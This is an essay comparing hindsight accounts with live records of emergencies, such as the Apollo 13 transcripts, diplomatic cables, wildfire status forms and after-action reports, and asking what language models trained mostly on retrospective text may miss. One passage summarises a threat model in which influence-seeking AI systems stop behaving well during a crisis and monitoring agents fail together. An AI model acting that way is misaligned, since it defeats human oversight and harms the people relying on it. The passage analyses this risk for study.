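# Hindsight accounts and live decision records of emergencies: what AI systems can and cannot learn from each

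## The argument, and two ways of recording the same emergency

Much of the available writing about wars, disasters and epidemics was produced afterwards. Inquiry reports, histories, memoirs and encyclopedia entries are retrospective accounts, written by people who knew how the emergency ended. Radio transcripts, logs, and the dated summaries that responders call situation reports are live records of what people said or wrote during the emergency, before they knew the outcome.

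The difference matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots and many automated assistants, learn most of what they know from large amounts of text. If people who knew the outcome wrote most of that text, a model may learn a good deal about how emergencies turned out and rather less about how to act during one. Whether this is true, and how much it would matter, depends on several separate claims, which one unusually well-recorded case helps to show.

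### Fifteen minutes of Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970 three American astronauts, James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise, were on their way to the Moon. They travelled in a command module with a lunar module docked to its nose. Behind them was a service module, which held two oxygen tanks and the fuel cells that turned oxygen and hydrogen into electricity. Almost 55 hours and 55 minutes into the flight, one of the oxygen tanks exploded. Nobody aboard or on the ground knew at the time that a tank had exploded.

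Recordings survive of the radio link and of the internal voice loop on which the flight director, Gene Kranz, talked to the controllers in Houston. *Day 3, part 2*, a chapter of the online Apollo Flight Journal (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015), prints the two together with times to the second. Swigert reported a problem 27 seconds after the explosion. Lovell then reported low voltage on main bus B, one of two lines that carried direct current around the ship. The guidance officer told Kranz that the onboard computer had restarted for unknown reasons. Within a minute of the explosion, Sy Liebergot, the controller responsible for electrical power, offered Kranz a first diagnosis of "some instrumentation funnies", meaning that the sensors might be wrong and the spacecraft fine.

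The guess was reasonable, because the quantity sensor in that same oxygen tank had failed earlier in the day, and sensors for suit pressure and drinking water had also malfunctioned during the flight. Two fuel cells failing at once was harder to believe than bad data. Some of the next reports also supported the guess. Haise reported a "pretty large bang" but said the voltage was looking good again. He added that the jolt must have rocked the tank's sensor, which now read at the top of its scale. Then bus B fell to zero and bus A dropped to about 25.5 volts, below its alarm limit of 26.25. Liebergot suggested reconnecting two of the fuel cells. The crew tried, but no reactants flowed. More than six minutes in, Kranz was still asking, "Are we looking at instrumentation or have we got a real problem, or what?"

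At the same time, the thrusters were firing almost continuously, and the main antenna had lost its link. A controller called in about the lunar module's heaters, and Kranz put it off to solve one problem at a time. When Lovell reported that the damaged tank now read zero, Liebergot blamed the reading on a loss of alternating current to the tank's sensor. Lovell agreed, then immediately mentioned that the ship was venting something into space.

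That was fourteen minutes after the explosion, and a faulty sensor could not explain it. Kranz asked everyone to think about what might be venting. About a minute and a half later he told them to keep cool, reminded them that the lunar module was sound and could help bring the crew home, and warned against making things worse by guessing.

NASA's *Apollo 13*, a mission summary last updated in 2023, covers the same quarter of an hour in a few short paragraphs. They begin with the statement that "oxygen tank No. 2 blew up", then describe the warning lights, the lost fuel cells and the gas outside the window as successive signs of a disaster the reader already knows about.

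| | Transcripts in Woods and colleagues | Later summary by NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unknown; controllers suspect the sensors | A tank explosion, traced to heater switches unsuited to 65-volt power |
| Lead-up | A routine request to stir the tanks | A damaged tank, eight hours of overheating on the ground, warning signs that went "unheeded" |
| Misleading readings | Voltage recovers; the tank's gauge goes to the top of its scale | Absent |
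| Remedies that failed | Reconnecting two fuel cells | Absent |
| Competing problems | Thrusters, antenna, computer restart, lunar module heaters | Absent |
| The venting | "A gas of some sort" | Oxygen from the last remaining tank |
| Ending | Open | The crew's safe return; a "successful failure" |

Length explains some of the omissions, because a short summary has to leave out most of what people said in fifteen busy minutes. The NASA page does include one false start, the crew's attempt to shut a hatch against a cabin leak that did not exist. But length does not explain why nearly everything it kept had turned out to be true.

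Lovell (1975), in *Apollo Expeditions To The Moon*, tells the story in largely the same words as the later NASA page. But after describing the gauges, Lovell asks, "Were these just instrument malfunctions?" Repeated exchanges about faulty sensors in 1970 had become a single question by 1975, and the NASA page leaves that question out.

Lovell also later described the explosion as slightly stronger. In the crew's 1970 technical debriefing, quoted by Woods and colleagues, he remembered a dull bang without much vibration. In the 1975 chapter, he described a sharp bang and vibration. By then he saw "omens" in the preparations for the flight, and wrote that "with the wisdom of hindsight" he should have insisted on a new tank.

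The chapter also describes how an episode can be left out of the story because it ended well. Lovell's worst scare came later in the flight, when debris hid the stars and the crew had to check their navigation against the Sun before a long engine burn. The check worked, and hardly anyone noticed the scare afterwards, partly because the press received a garbled transcription and partly because there seemed little point in discussing a crisis already averted. An hour after the check, Gerald Griffin, the flight director on duty, told his briefing only that it "turned out real well". He later found his own log of that moment almost illegible from nerves.

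Live records have faults too. The news agency UPI (1970) reported an "electrical failure", a fair summary of what people knew then, but it misquoted the first call from the spacecraft and could not tell whether Swigert or Haise had made it. Later editors corrected this. A live record and a hindsight account can also appear in the same document. Between the request to stir the tanks and the first alarm, Woods and colleagues insert a full explanation of the damaged wiring, and they describe flicking the switch as "setting events into inevitable motion". A person or machine reading that page in order learns the cause before the emergency starts.

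### What a perfect witness could not write

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto explained why even a flawless live record would lack some sentences found in a later history. The recent manuscript *What did Danto show?* restates his argument before criticising it. Danto imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows every event as it happens and records it accurately. In 1618 the chronicler could record the Defenestration of Prague, usually taken to have triggered the Thirty Years War, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the war's length still lay in the future. Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of one event that refers to later events.

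For example, NASA's summary reports that nine hours before the explosion, Houston told the crew it was "bored to tears", and adds that nobody would mention boredom again for a long time. No one, not even the ideal chronicler, could have written that last part when the remark was made.

"Oxygen tank No. 2 blew up" is a different sort of sentence. It was already true when Swigert called Houston, and the chronicler would have recorded it at once. The controllers missed it because they could not see inside the service module. So a retrospective account can give its reader both facts that were true but hidden and facts that were not yet true, while the people deciding had neither. Looking harder can uncover a hidden fact, as it did when Lovell looked out of the window, but it could not have told Houston whether the crew would get home. Someone in Kranz's position has to judge which sort of fact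 is missing, and whether waiting for another reading is worth the time. A text that supplies both sorts from the start offers little practice in making those judgments.

*What did Danto show?* argues that all this hardly matters in practice, because everyone already knows that explanations of unsettled matters have to wait. That may well be right for historians. But the manuscript deals with explaining events and sets aside prediction and intervention, which are most of what an emergency calls for. Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) also tested Danto's claim empirically in *Predicting history*, using diplomatic cables, and found historical significance extremely hard to predict.

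The transcripts preserve what a decision maker knew, doubted, could do and had time for at the moment of choosing, which may be called the decision context. A reader who loses sight of it can easily fall into hindsight bias or outcome bias. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows its outcome. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision maker knew at the time. It is hindsight bias to think that Liebergot should obviously have seen a burst tank, and outcome bias to fault him for suspecting the sensors merely because their readings turned out to be correct.

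### How a language model learns, and what an agent is

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its developers assemble a training corpus, a body of text that usually includes a great deal of the public web. In the main stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that really follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that this token would have scored higher. Over the whole corpus, training pushes down the sum

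−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it.

The formula has no term for when an author wrote or what the author knew. A sentence from 1975 counts the same as one from the middle of the crisis, and the most common patterns in the corpus have the most influence. In NASA's summary, the words around the bang are about a burst tank, while in the transcripts the words after it are about a sensor. A model can learn both patterns and which kind of document each belongs in. But if the corpus holds a thousand hindsight accounts for every live record, the model trains far more on the first pattern.

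Developers can also connect a model to tools, so that its output runs a program, sends a message or changes a setting, and the result comes back to the model as new text. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in this way, each affecting what it sees next. An agent in Liebergot's position would have to pick a remedy, watch the readings change and pick again, using up time and battery power with each attempt. Reading about someone doing this is different from doing it. But developers also train agents by trial and error on tasks, so an agent might learn through practice a skill that is missing from the text.

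### The five premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Most text about crises is retrospective.
2. Live records are mostly missing from the text that models learn from, because organisations withhold them, lose them or never make them.
3. Hindsight changes what people write. Authors who know the ending choose and arrange events in its light, and tend to leave out doubts, false leads and options that came to nothing.
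4. A learner inherits the change. A model trained on such text absorbs a picture of emergencies in which the cause is plain, and sees few examples of people choosing before it was.
5. The loss matters when an agent must act in an emergency whose outcome is still open.

The first two premises are similar, but one can be true without the other. A corpus could be 99 per cent retrospective and still hold more live material than a person could read in a lifetime, and the argument would then have to rest on proportions. The live record of Apollo 13 is public, and the case lends some support to the third premise, though it is only one case.

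The fourth is the most open to dispute. Careful histories report what people believed at the time, and a model might reconstruct the decision context from them. It could also learn to reason under uncertainty from different material, such as the messages engineers send while a computer system is failing. The fifth would weaken if emergencies mostly call for knowledge that retrospective accounts convey well. Those accounts are plainly better for some purposes. An engineer redesigning the oxygen tank, for example, needs to know about the heater switches, and nothing in the controllers' conversation would help.

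Danto, writing about historians, not machines, gave a philosophical reason for the third premise, and Lovell's chapter adds a participant's testimony. Part of the fifth appears in a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano about automated systems that fail when a crisis takes them outside the conditions of their training. None of the three argues for premises 1, 2 and 4 or combines the steps into one argument, so the five-step version is a reconstruction.

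Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) also suggests why the question could matter beyond one agent handling one emergency badly. It describes a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together and society cannot recover. Christiano thought this would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock makes a few systems malfunction, their failures enlarge the disturbance, and the larger disturbance pushes more systems outside the conditions they trained in, while frightened people make mistakes of their own. His main worry was about systems that had learned to seek influence and would stop behaving well once a collapse gave them more to gain. He does not discuss hindsight in training text, and he concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. If the five premises hold, they would add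 a more mundane reason for failures to coincide. Agents from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so all of them, including any agent whose job is to check the others, may lack whatever that text leaves out about acting in mid-crisis. Dung and Mai (2025) raise a parallel concern about AI safety techniques, where stacking several protections helps only to the extent that they do not all fail under the same conditions.

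## What is written during emergencies, and how much of it is public

Apollo 13 left an unusually full public record because NASA taped its controllers' private conversation, kept the tapes and released them. Fire services, armies, airlines and hospitals also make records during emergencies, but few of them do all three. The argument's first two premises, that most crisis text is retrospective and that models see few live records, depend largely on what these organisations record, keep and release.

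| Live record | What it contains | Who holds it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch and control-room logs | Emergency calls, times, units sent, operators' notes | Police, fire and ambulance services | Some cities publish call times and types; audio usually needs a request, and agencies erase much of it after a set period |
| Situation reports | Casualties, needs, measures taken, short forecasts | Governments, UN agencies, charities | Many, especially from the UN; governments' internal versions often not |
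| US incident status forms (ICS-209) | State of a fire or other large incident, crews, forecasts, plans | US fire agencies | Yes, from 1999, almost all about wildfires |
| Military and diplomatic cables | Reports, requests, instructions, notes of talks | Defence and foreign ministries | Often secret for decades, apart from leaks |
| Cockpit recordings | The crew's speech and other cockpit sounds | Accident investigators, airlines | US law bars investigators from releasing the audio; transcripts appear after major accidents |
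| Utility and hospital logs | Equipment readings, operators' actions, patients' treatment | Companies, hospitals | Rarely, for commercial or privacy reasons |
| Staff messages | Doubts, arguments, informal decisions | Employers, or individuals on their own phones | Seldom, unless a court or an inquiry obtains them |

How an emergency ends can affect whether a record of it survives. Many airliners carry a voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of sound, recording over anything older. A crash cuts the power, which preserves those two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the crew landed safely, and the recorder kept running until it had recorded over the whole episode. Lovell's navigation scare was similarly left out of the Apollo 13 story because it ended well.

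### Status reports

US agencies have published one large set of live records. When a wildfire or other incident grows big enough to need outside help, its managers fill in form ICS-209, the Incident Status Summary. *All-hazards dataset mined from the US National Incident Management System 1999–2020* (St. Denis, Short and colleagues, 2023) compiles 187,160 of these forms from 35,170 incidents.

A member of the planning staff usually completes the form, once in each operational period (the time covered by one plan), or sooner if the last version is out of date. It has spaces for the area burnt, the weather, the crews and aircraft at work, injuries, threatened buildings and the cost so far. It also has spaces for forecasts of where the fire will spread, how large it will get, what the team will run short of and when the team will contain the fire. Later forms for the same fire show how good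 the forecasts were. The archive is therefore promising for AI, because a developer could give a model Monday's form and score its predictions against Tuesday's.

The collection covers little besides wildland fires, which account for 98.4 per cent of the forms. Fewer than 700 incidents in 22 years were of other kinds, such as hurricanes, floods, chemical spills or civil unrest. Agencies did not have to use the system on large incidents until the 2006 fiscal year, so earlier records may have large gaps, and the published data may exclude sensitive reports. The form is meant for higher-level officials, who decide which fire gets the next helicopter. It has space for planned actions but not for options the team considered and rejected.

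St. Denis and colleagues also smoothed some values across successive reports to make the data fit for research. This helps people who study how fires grow, but it can remove wrong figures that a team believed at the time, which anyone reconstructing the team's decisions would want to see. The unsmoothed forms are still available in yearly backups for 1999 to 2024 on *Wildfire.gov*, a US government site. *Two and a half decades of United States wildfire burn zone disaster data* used these backups as a source.

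Epidemics and humanitarian crises also have public records. The World Health Organization (WHO) published daily situation reports on Covid-19 from 21 January until August 2020, then weekly updates. ReliefWeb, a site run by the UN's humanitarian office, collects reports from governments, UN agencies and charities during their response. News organisations run live pages with timestamped entries.

Given all this, it would be wrong to call live records "largely absent" from public text without saying which kind. News coverage also counts against the first premise, because reporters write a great deal during a disaster, and for many recent emergencies there may well be more live coverage than later history. But reporters are rarely in the control room, and situation reports generally go out after somebody has checked and approved them. These reports contain case counts, road closures and official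 measures, and a remark like Kranz's "have we got a real problem, or what?" would probably be cut. The premise about missing records is much stronger for internal reasoning of that kind than for summaries of the situation.

### Cables and secrecy

Diplomatic cables, the secure messages that embassies exchange with their capital, contain internal reasoning, so historians use them heavily, as they do the White House tapes of 1962. The US State Department began storing cables electronically in 1973, and researchers have traced in unusual detail what happened to them afterwards.

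*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports that the State Department's electronic files had grown to 27 million records by 2006. Archivists used subject tags to decide what to preserve. They kept everything under 93 tags for political, military, economic, social and technical affairs, and sampled about seven thousand cables from the other 95 tags to see which of those were worth saving. Most of what they discarded concerned visas, personnel and accounts. Because drafters had chosen the tags when they sent the cables, a crisis did not have to become famous for its cables to survive.

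Reviewers withdrew 410,539 of the cables from the 1970s that archivists meant to keep, releasing only details such as date, sender and subject. Another 128,026 had no text in the electronic system. Souza and colleagues could use 981,083 cables.

*Machine Made History*, from History Lab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a similar situation for 1973 to 1977. Of 1.7 million cables, the text of 330,000, or about one in five, was "still secret". The word "secret" is a little misleading, because Souza and colleagues found that 5.2 per cent of the withdrawn cables had originally been labelled Secret, compared with 5.3 per cent of the released ones. Many were withheld to protect people's personal details. A government that wanted to publish every old state secret would therefore still have to withhold or edit many live records.

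US rules automatically declassify most records after 25 years, with exemptions, but a reviewer may still have to go through them before release. When someone requested 450,000 pages of email from three aides to Hillary Clinton, a former secretary of state, the State Department estimated that the review would take 75 years. The department now generates an estimated one to two billion emails a year. The US government spent more than $16 billion protecting classified information in 2015, and Souza and colleagues calculated that the $4.5 billion increase over the previous two years was more than ten times the entire budget of the National Archives. The Archives estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of federal records are worth keeping permanently.

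Leaks have made some of these records public early. In 2010 WikiLeaks released almost 400,000 US field reports from the war in Iraq, many of them only a few lines long and written within hours of a bombing or firefight. It also obtained 251,000 diplomatic cables, which Souza and colleagues estimate were 5 to 6 per cent of all those sent between 2005 and 2010. Their estimate assumes that the leaked cables were a random sample, which the researchers doubt because the cables mention the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia. An AI system could learn a lot from leaked records, but it could not safely infer from them what an ordinary day at an embassy was like.

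### Messages that disappeared

More sensitive cables were more likely to be among the 128,026 without text. Souza and colleagues found that text was missing from 22 per cent of cables marked Secret, compared with 6.5 per cent of the least sensitive ones. In one special category for the most senior officials, only 38 per cent of cables still had their text.

The database contains almost no cables from the first half of December 1975. During those two weeks, President Gerald Ford and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met the Indonesian president Suharto in Jakarta, and Ford signalled that the United States would not object to an invasion of East Timor. A printed copy of the cable describing the meeting survived, and the government released it in full in 2001. Later that December, a US diplomat sent a cable that seemed to confirm that American law had been broken. Kissinger was furious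 and complained that "everything on paper will be used against me". That cable is also missing from the database. There are other gaps around the time of the 1976 coup in Argentina and Syria's move into Lebanon.

The National Archives attributes some of the losses to transfers between computer systems and says other cables were deleted on purpose. Many of the missing texts exist on microfilm, and Souza and colleagues caution that the pattern cannot prove anyone's motive. Whatever the motive, the electronic collection available to a learner is least complete for some of the most sensitive decisions. Judging by Kissinger's complaint, officials may never have put other thoughts on paper.

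Phones have since made records easier to lose. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked ministers and advisers for their WhatsApp messages, but about 5,000 of Boris Johnson's, from late January to June 2020, could not be recovered from an old phone. Johnson, then prime minister, denied deleting them. The gap covers the weeks when the government decided on the first national lockdown. The inquiry did obtain many other messages and published some as exhibits, with the doubts, quarrels and insults left in. They are probably the closest British pandemic equivalent to Houston's voice loop, and the public can read them only because the inquiry had legal powers to demand them.

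### After-action reports

After an emergency, the organisation that handled it often writes an after-action report. The US Army developed the practice, and hospitals, health departments and city governments later adopted it. *Practitioner Perspectives on After Action Reports for Cross-Organizational Emergency Preparedness Learning* (Boogard, 2025) describes how US agencies produce these reports. Staff first give feedback, often in a quick debrief called a "hot wash". Someone then drafts a report, commonly using a template from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and managers approve it. Some agencies send the draft through several working groups, while others let the office that wrote it approve it. An improvement plan then lists corrections for the agency to make.

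The people writing these reports know how the emergency turned out, are short of time, and often work for the organisation they are judging. Boogard interviewed 12 people who handle such reports for public bodies and partner organisations in Seattle. They described too few staff, too little interest from leaders, and "100-page" documents that went unused. Several doubted that their own reports would help other organisations, although they often found other organisations' reports worth reading.

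*Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2012) examined 91 of the roughly 400 reports in a federal database. The 91 reports covered the 2009–10 flu pandemic and Hurricanes Katrina, Gustav and Ike. Two reviewers read each one separately and sorted the problems it described into themes. Confusion over roles was the most common complaint about running an emergency operations centre, making up 23 per cent of the 179 statements on that subject. Difficulty with situation reports came third, at 14 per cent, often because staff had compiled them from incomplete data.

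Savoia and colleagues found much less information on what had caused these problems. Many reports gave no specific examples and did not try to find root causes. One agency recommended a "robust crisis emergency response communication plan" without explaining what would be in it. More than 90 per cent of the hurricane reports did not cover warning the public, though it seems unlikely that this was never a problem. The study covered only two types of emergency, and the reports are now well over a decade old. But Boogard cites a later review by Barnett and colleagues of 16 hurricane reports from 2005 to 2017, which also found uneven coverage and little objective data.

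For a language model, the missing examples may matter more than the vague recommendations. "Confusion over roles" is accurate, but it leaves out who thought they were in charge, why they thought so, and how anyone found out they were wrong.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, offers a less innocent explanation for poor reports. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that officials often produce them to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". In a summary for The Society Pages, a social science site, Birkland describes five common responses to a disaster:

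- a government changes policy at once, without trying to learn anything
- it holds a plainly incomplete investigation
- it investigates and then makes changes that have little to do with the findings
- it investigates carefully and nothing changes
- it investigates carefully and acts on what it learned

Birkland counts the first three as "fantasy learning". His example of the last is the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, because NASA responded by inspecting heat shields more closely and taking steps to stop foam damaging the wings.

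Birkland gives examples of each pattern but does not count how often each occurs, and he acknowledges that it is hard to test whether anyone has learned from a disaster. Still, he describes how people bring old goals to a new disaster, so a report's "lessons" may be things its sponsors already wanted. Such goals could also distort an account written during an emergency, so this problem does not depend on hindsight.

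Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, also found that reports had raised similar problems of command for decades. A model trained on all of these reports would repeatedly see the advice to establish a clear chain of command, and might repeat it fluently without having seen many examples of someone doing so while the radios were failing.

In *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, Stoto and colleagues (2019) conclude that organisations learn most from reviews when organisers choose incidents for their learning value, involve a broad range of people, allow time for reflection and look for root causes. Fear of legal liability and of the political response can discourage organisations from doing this.

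WHO advises governments to hold a review within three months of the end of an outbreak. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it introduced the intra-action review, which a country carries out in the middle of an emergency, while it can still change course. Participants look back over several months without knowing how the emergency will end, so the review is partly a retrospective account and partly a live record. Brennan and Abimbola (2024), in *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, searched WHO's website for countries that had published two comparable reviews of the same kind of emergency. They found only three: Botswana and South Sudan, each with two intra-action reviews on Covid-19, and Nigeria, with two after-action reviews on Lassa fever. Countries published more single reviews than pairs, but a reader would need a pair to see whether the first review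 led to anything.

Many after-action reports never reach the public either. Boogard describes them as scattered over many sites and hard to find. In Britain, debrief reports may circulate only locally, and when *Emergency planning and management in health care* reviewed the research in about 2013, nobody had made a structured attempt to collect and compare them. The US military keeps much of its material in a restricted database. Organisations hold back many of their hindsight accounts as well as many of their live records, so the argument cannot assume that only the live records are hidden.

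### What reaches a training corpus

A public record may still never reach a model. Developers gather most web text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. St. Denis and colleagues could not automate the download of the raw ICS-209 files, which suggests that an ordinary crawler would miss those files. They had to download them by hand. Souza and colleagues got their cables from the National Archives on DVD.

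Even if a crawler found all 187,160 ICS-209 forms, they would make up less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of FineWeb, an open training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024. That estimate is based on a guess of 500 words per form, or about 94 million words in total. Such a small share is a reason to expect live records to have little influence by default, but developers can give small sources extra weight or train on them separately.

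*Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages in web corpora into 24 topics and 24 formats. The formats include news articles, knowledge articles, personal blogs, and transcripts and interviews. None of them separates pages written during an emergency from pages written afterwards. A news article about a flood, for example, could have been written during the flood or on its tenth anniversary.

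Nobody appears to have measured the mix of live and retrospective crisis text in any training corpus. It looks feasible to do this for open corpora by estimating when pages about a few hundred named emergencies were written and comparing those dates with when each emergency ended. Until someone does, the first premise is a plausible guess, and a weaker one for recent events with heavy news coverage. The second premise has better support for internal logs and messages, because there is direct evidence that organisations have withheld or lost them. Commercial developers disclose little about their training data, so their models could have been trained on more of this material than the public web contains.

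### New access to closed records

Some AI systems may soon learn from records that are not public. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the models could read classified documents to answer questions but could not learn from them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in approved data centres, and the material could include live records that public text lacks, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

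The published accounts describe a plan, not training already under way, and officials intended to start with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (May 2026) covers the use of AI on classified systems, not training on the files those systems hold. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* also notes that the military versions would be separate models. Whatever they learned about acting in a crisis would probably not pass to an agent working for a hospital or a city.

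AI may also change what the public gets to read. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a trial in October 2026 of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. In his memo, Feinberg blamed existing procedures for wrong classifications and for delaying the release of important information. The government had mentioned frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in an earlier notice about the system. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thought automation could help, but warned that it could also make mistakes faster and that an adversary might piece together a secret from several documents that each looked harmless. Those worries could still delay the release of military records even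 if AI speeds up the sorting.

Companies' internal messages are already for sale. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* (2026) reports that cielo24, a transcription company, sold 13 years of emails, Slack messages and Jira tickets (records of tasks and faults) for "hundreds of thousands of dollars" when it closed. SimpleClosure, which helped arrange the sale, processed nearly 100 such deals in a year. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives lower prices for these deals, from $10,000 to $100,000 each. AI developers use material like this to build simulated workplaces where agents practise office tasks. SimpleClosure removes personal details first, though Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, called the privacy issues "quite substantial" because the data concerns "identifiable people".

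These archives record people making decisions before they knew the result, and sometimes before they knew whether the company would survive. An agent could learn from them how colleagues divide work, pass on bad news and change their minds. But the sellers are companies that shut down, so failed plans are overrepresented, and few of these companies are likely to have run a power grid or an ambulance service.

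## Archives compared with later histories and memoirs

Researchers can see how hindsight changes a story only by comparing a live record with a later account of the same events. Apollo 13 allowed one such comparison, covering fifteen minutes. Historians and data scientists have made larger comparisons using diplomatic cables and secret White House recordings.

### Two million cables and the few that historians chose

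To test Danto's argument, Risi and Sharma began with 1,952,029 State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine matters such as officials' travel and embassy social events. Decades later, the department's historians selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 per cent, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official series that by law must give a thorough, accurate and reliable account of American foreign policy. The researchers used that selection as their measure of historical importance and asked how well anyone could have predicted it when the cables were sent.

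The researchers first needed to know how important each cable had seemed at the time. Two historians read hundreds of cables closely and picked out 22 labels that suggested a cable's importance. "Cherokee", for example, meant that the president or the secretary of state should see the message. Each label received a positive or negative weight, and a cable's score was the sum of its weights. A high secrecy level raised the score and an administrative tag lowered it. The researchers admit that the weights were subjective.

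A cable whose score passed a chosen threshold counted as a prediction that historians would one day want it. Two measures describe how good such predictions are. Precision is the share of flagged cables that historians really did choose, and recall is the share of the chosen cables that the score flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Flagging every cable gives perfect recall but very poor precision, and flagging only one near-certain cable usually does the reverse. For each sample, the researchers reported the threshold with the highest F1.

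| Unchosen cables for each chosen one | F1 of the score | F1 if one flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (all the cables) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column, which follows from the formula, shows that the diplomats' impressions had some value even in the full collection, where the score did more than twenty times better than flagging everything. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, including the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. But 0.05 is still very poor in absolute terms, largely because chosen cables are so rare. In the 1979 cables, the score wrongly flagged only about one in 430 unchosen cables, but there were so many of them that false alarms outnumbered correct picks by 44 to 1.

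To test whether a better observer could have predicted the historians' choices, Risi and Sharma trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into groups, on the cables of 1973 to 1978 and the historians' choices among them. They then used it to sort the cables of 1979. Besides the labels, the classifier could use each message's subject matter, expressed as a mixture of 500 topics.

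| Cables from 1979 | Score from labels | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen but missed | 151 | 141 |
| F1 | about 0.04 | about 0.14 |

The classifier did about four times better, mostly by raising fewer false alarms, but it still missed five of every six cables that historians chose. Of the 173 cables it wrongly flagged, 83 were arguably reasonable choices, because they covered the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly, and historians rarely print every message on a subject. Counting those 83 as correct raises F1 to about 0.24. The misses are harder to defend. One was an unclassified administrative message from a review of the department's refusal to hire gay people. The classifier gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable, but scholars now see it as marking an important moment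 in the history of gay rights.

The official series is also an imperfect guide to which records mattered. The Federation of American Scientists' *History of 1953 CIA Covert Action in Iran to be Published* (2014) recounts that the series' 1989 volume on Iran left out the CIA's part in overthrowing the country's government in 1953. A corrected volume took more than two decades, and History News Network's *State Department Finally Releases Updated Official History of Mosaddeq Coup* describes years of internal argument before it appeared. Omissions may also affect the 1979 test. More than a year after Risi and Sharma published, the State Department (2020) released its volume on the seizure of American hostages in Tehran in November 1979. Any cable from 1979 that first appeared there would have counted as unimportant in their test. They also did not measure how far two teams of historians would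 agree, so nobody knows what F1 a perfect forecaster could have reached.

The study is useful for the argument about emergencies, but only indirectly, because historic cables are not necessarily urgent and many of the chosen ones concern slow negotiations. The historians also reprinted the documents without rewriting them, so the study cannot show that hindsight distorts what people write. It does show how much hindsight can change a reader's picture of events through selection alone. Someone who learns about the 1970s from the official series reads live records in their original words, but sees none of the thousand or so other messages that officials had to deal with for each one chosen.

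### The White House tapes and *Thirteen Days*

A well-known comparison between a live record and a memoir concerns the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and a group of advisers called ExComm debated for thirteen days how to respond, and Kennedy secretly recorded the meetings. He ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

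Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote *Thirteen Days*, which was published in 1969, after his death, and has never gone out of print. Sheldon Stern, the historian at the Kennedy Library from 1977 to 1999, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the recordings. He expected them to match the book, but in *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, published by History News Network, he lists many points on which they differ.

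The first concerns Robert Kennedy's own position. His private papers contained a remark from the opening day, that bombing Cuba would "kill an awful lot of people". Arthur Schlesinger, a historian with special access to the papers, quoted it in a 1978 biography as evidence that Robert had been "a dove from the start". The papers recorded his words accurately but left out the context. On the tape, Robert makes the remark while arguing that air strikes would be too weak and that the United States should invade.

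*Thirteen Days* also states that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had other duties and often could not attend. But Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings, where he was the only participant who openly challenged Robert's more warlike proposals.

The third is about how the crisis ended. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in exchange for a promise not to invade. The next day he also demanded the removal of the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy took credit for suggesting that the president ignore the second letter and accept the first, which admirers later called the "Trollope ploy". On the tapes, nearly all the advisers want to refuse the trade over Turkey, but the president resists them, and he then made the trade secretly.

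Most of this looks more like self-interest than hindsight. Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to the president, reportedly read a draft after the assassination and told Robert, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Robert, who was running for the Senate in 1964, supposedly replied, "He's not running, and I am." Stern heard the story second-hand and knows of another version, but the political motive is plain enough. The account of the Trollope ploy also concealed a deal the administration had promised to keep secret.

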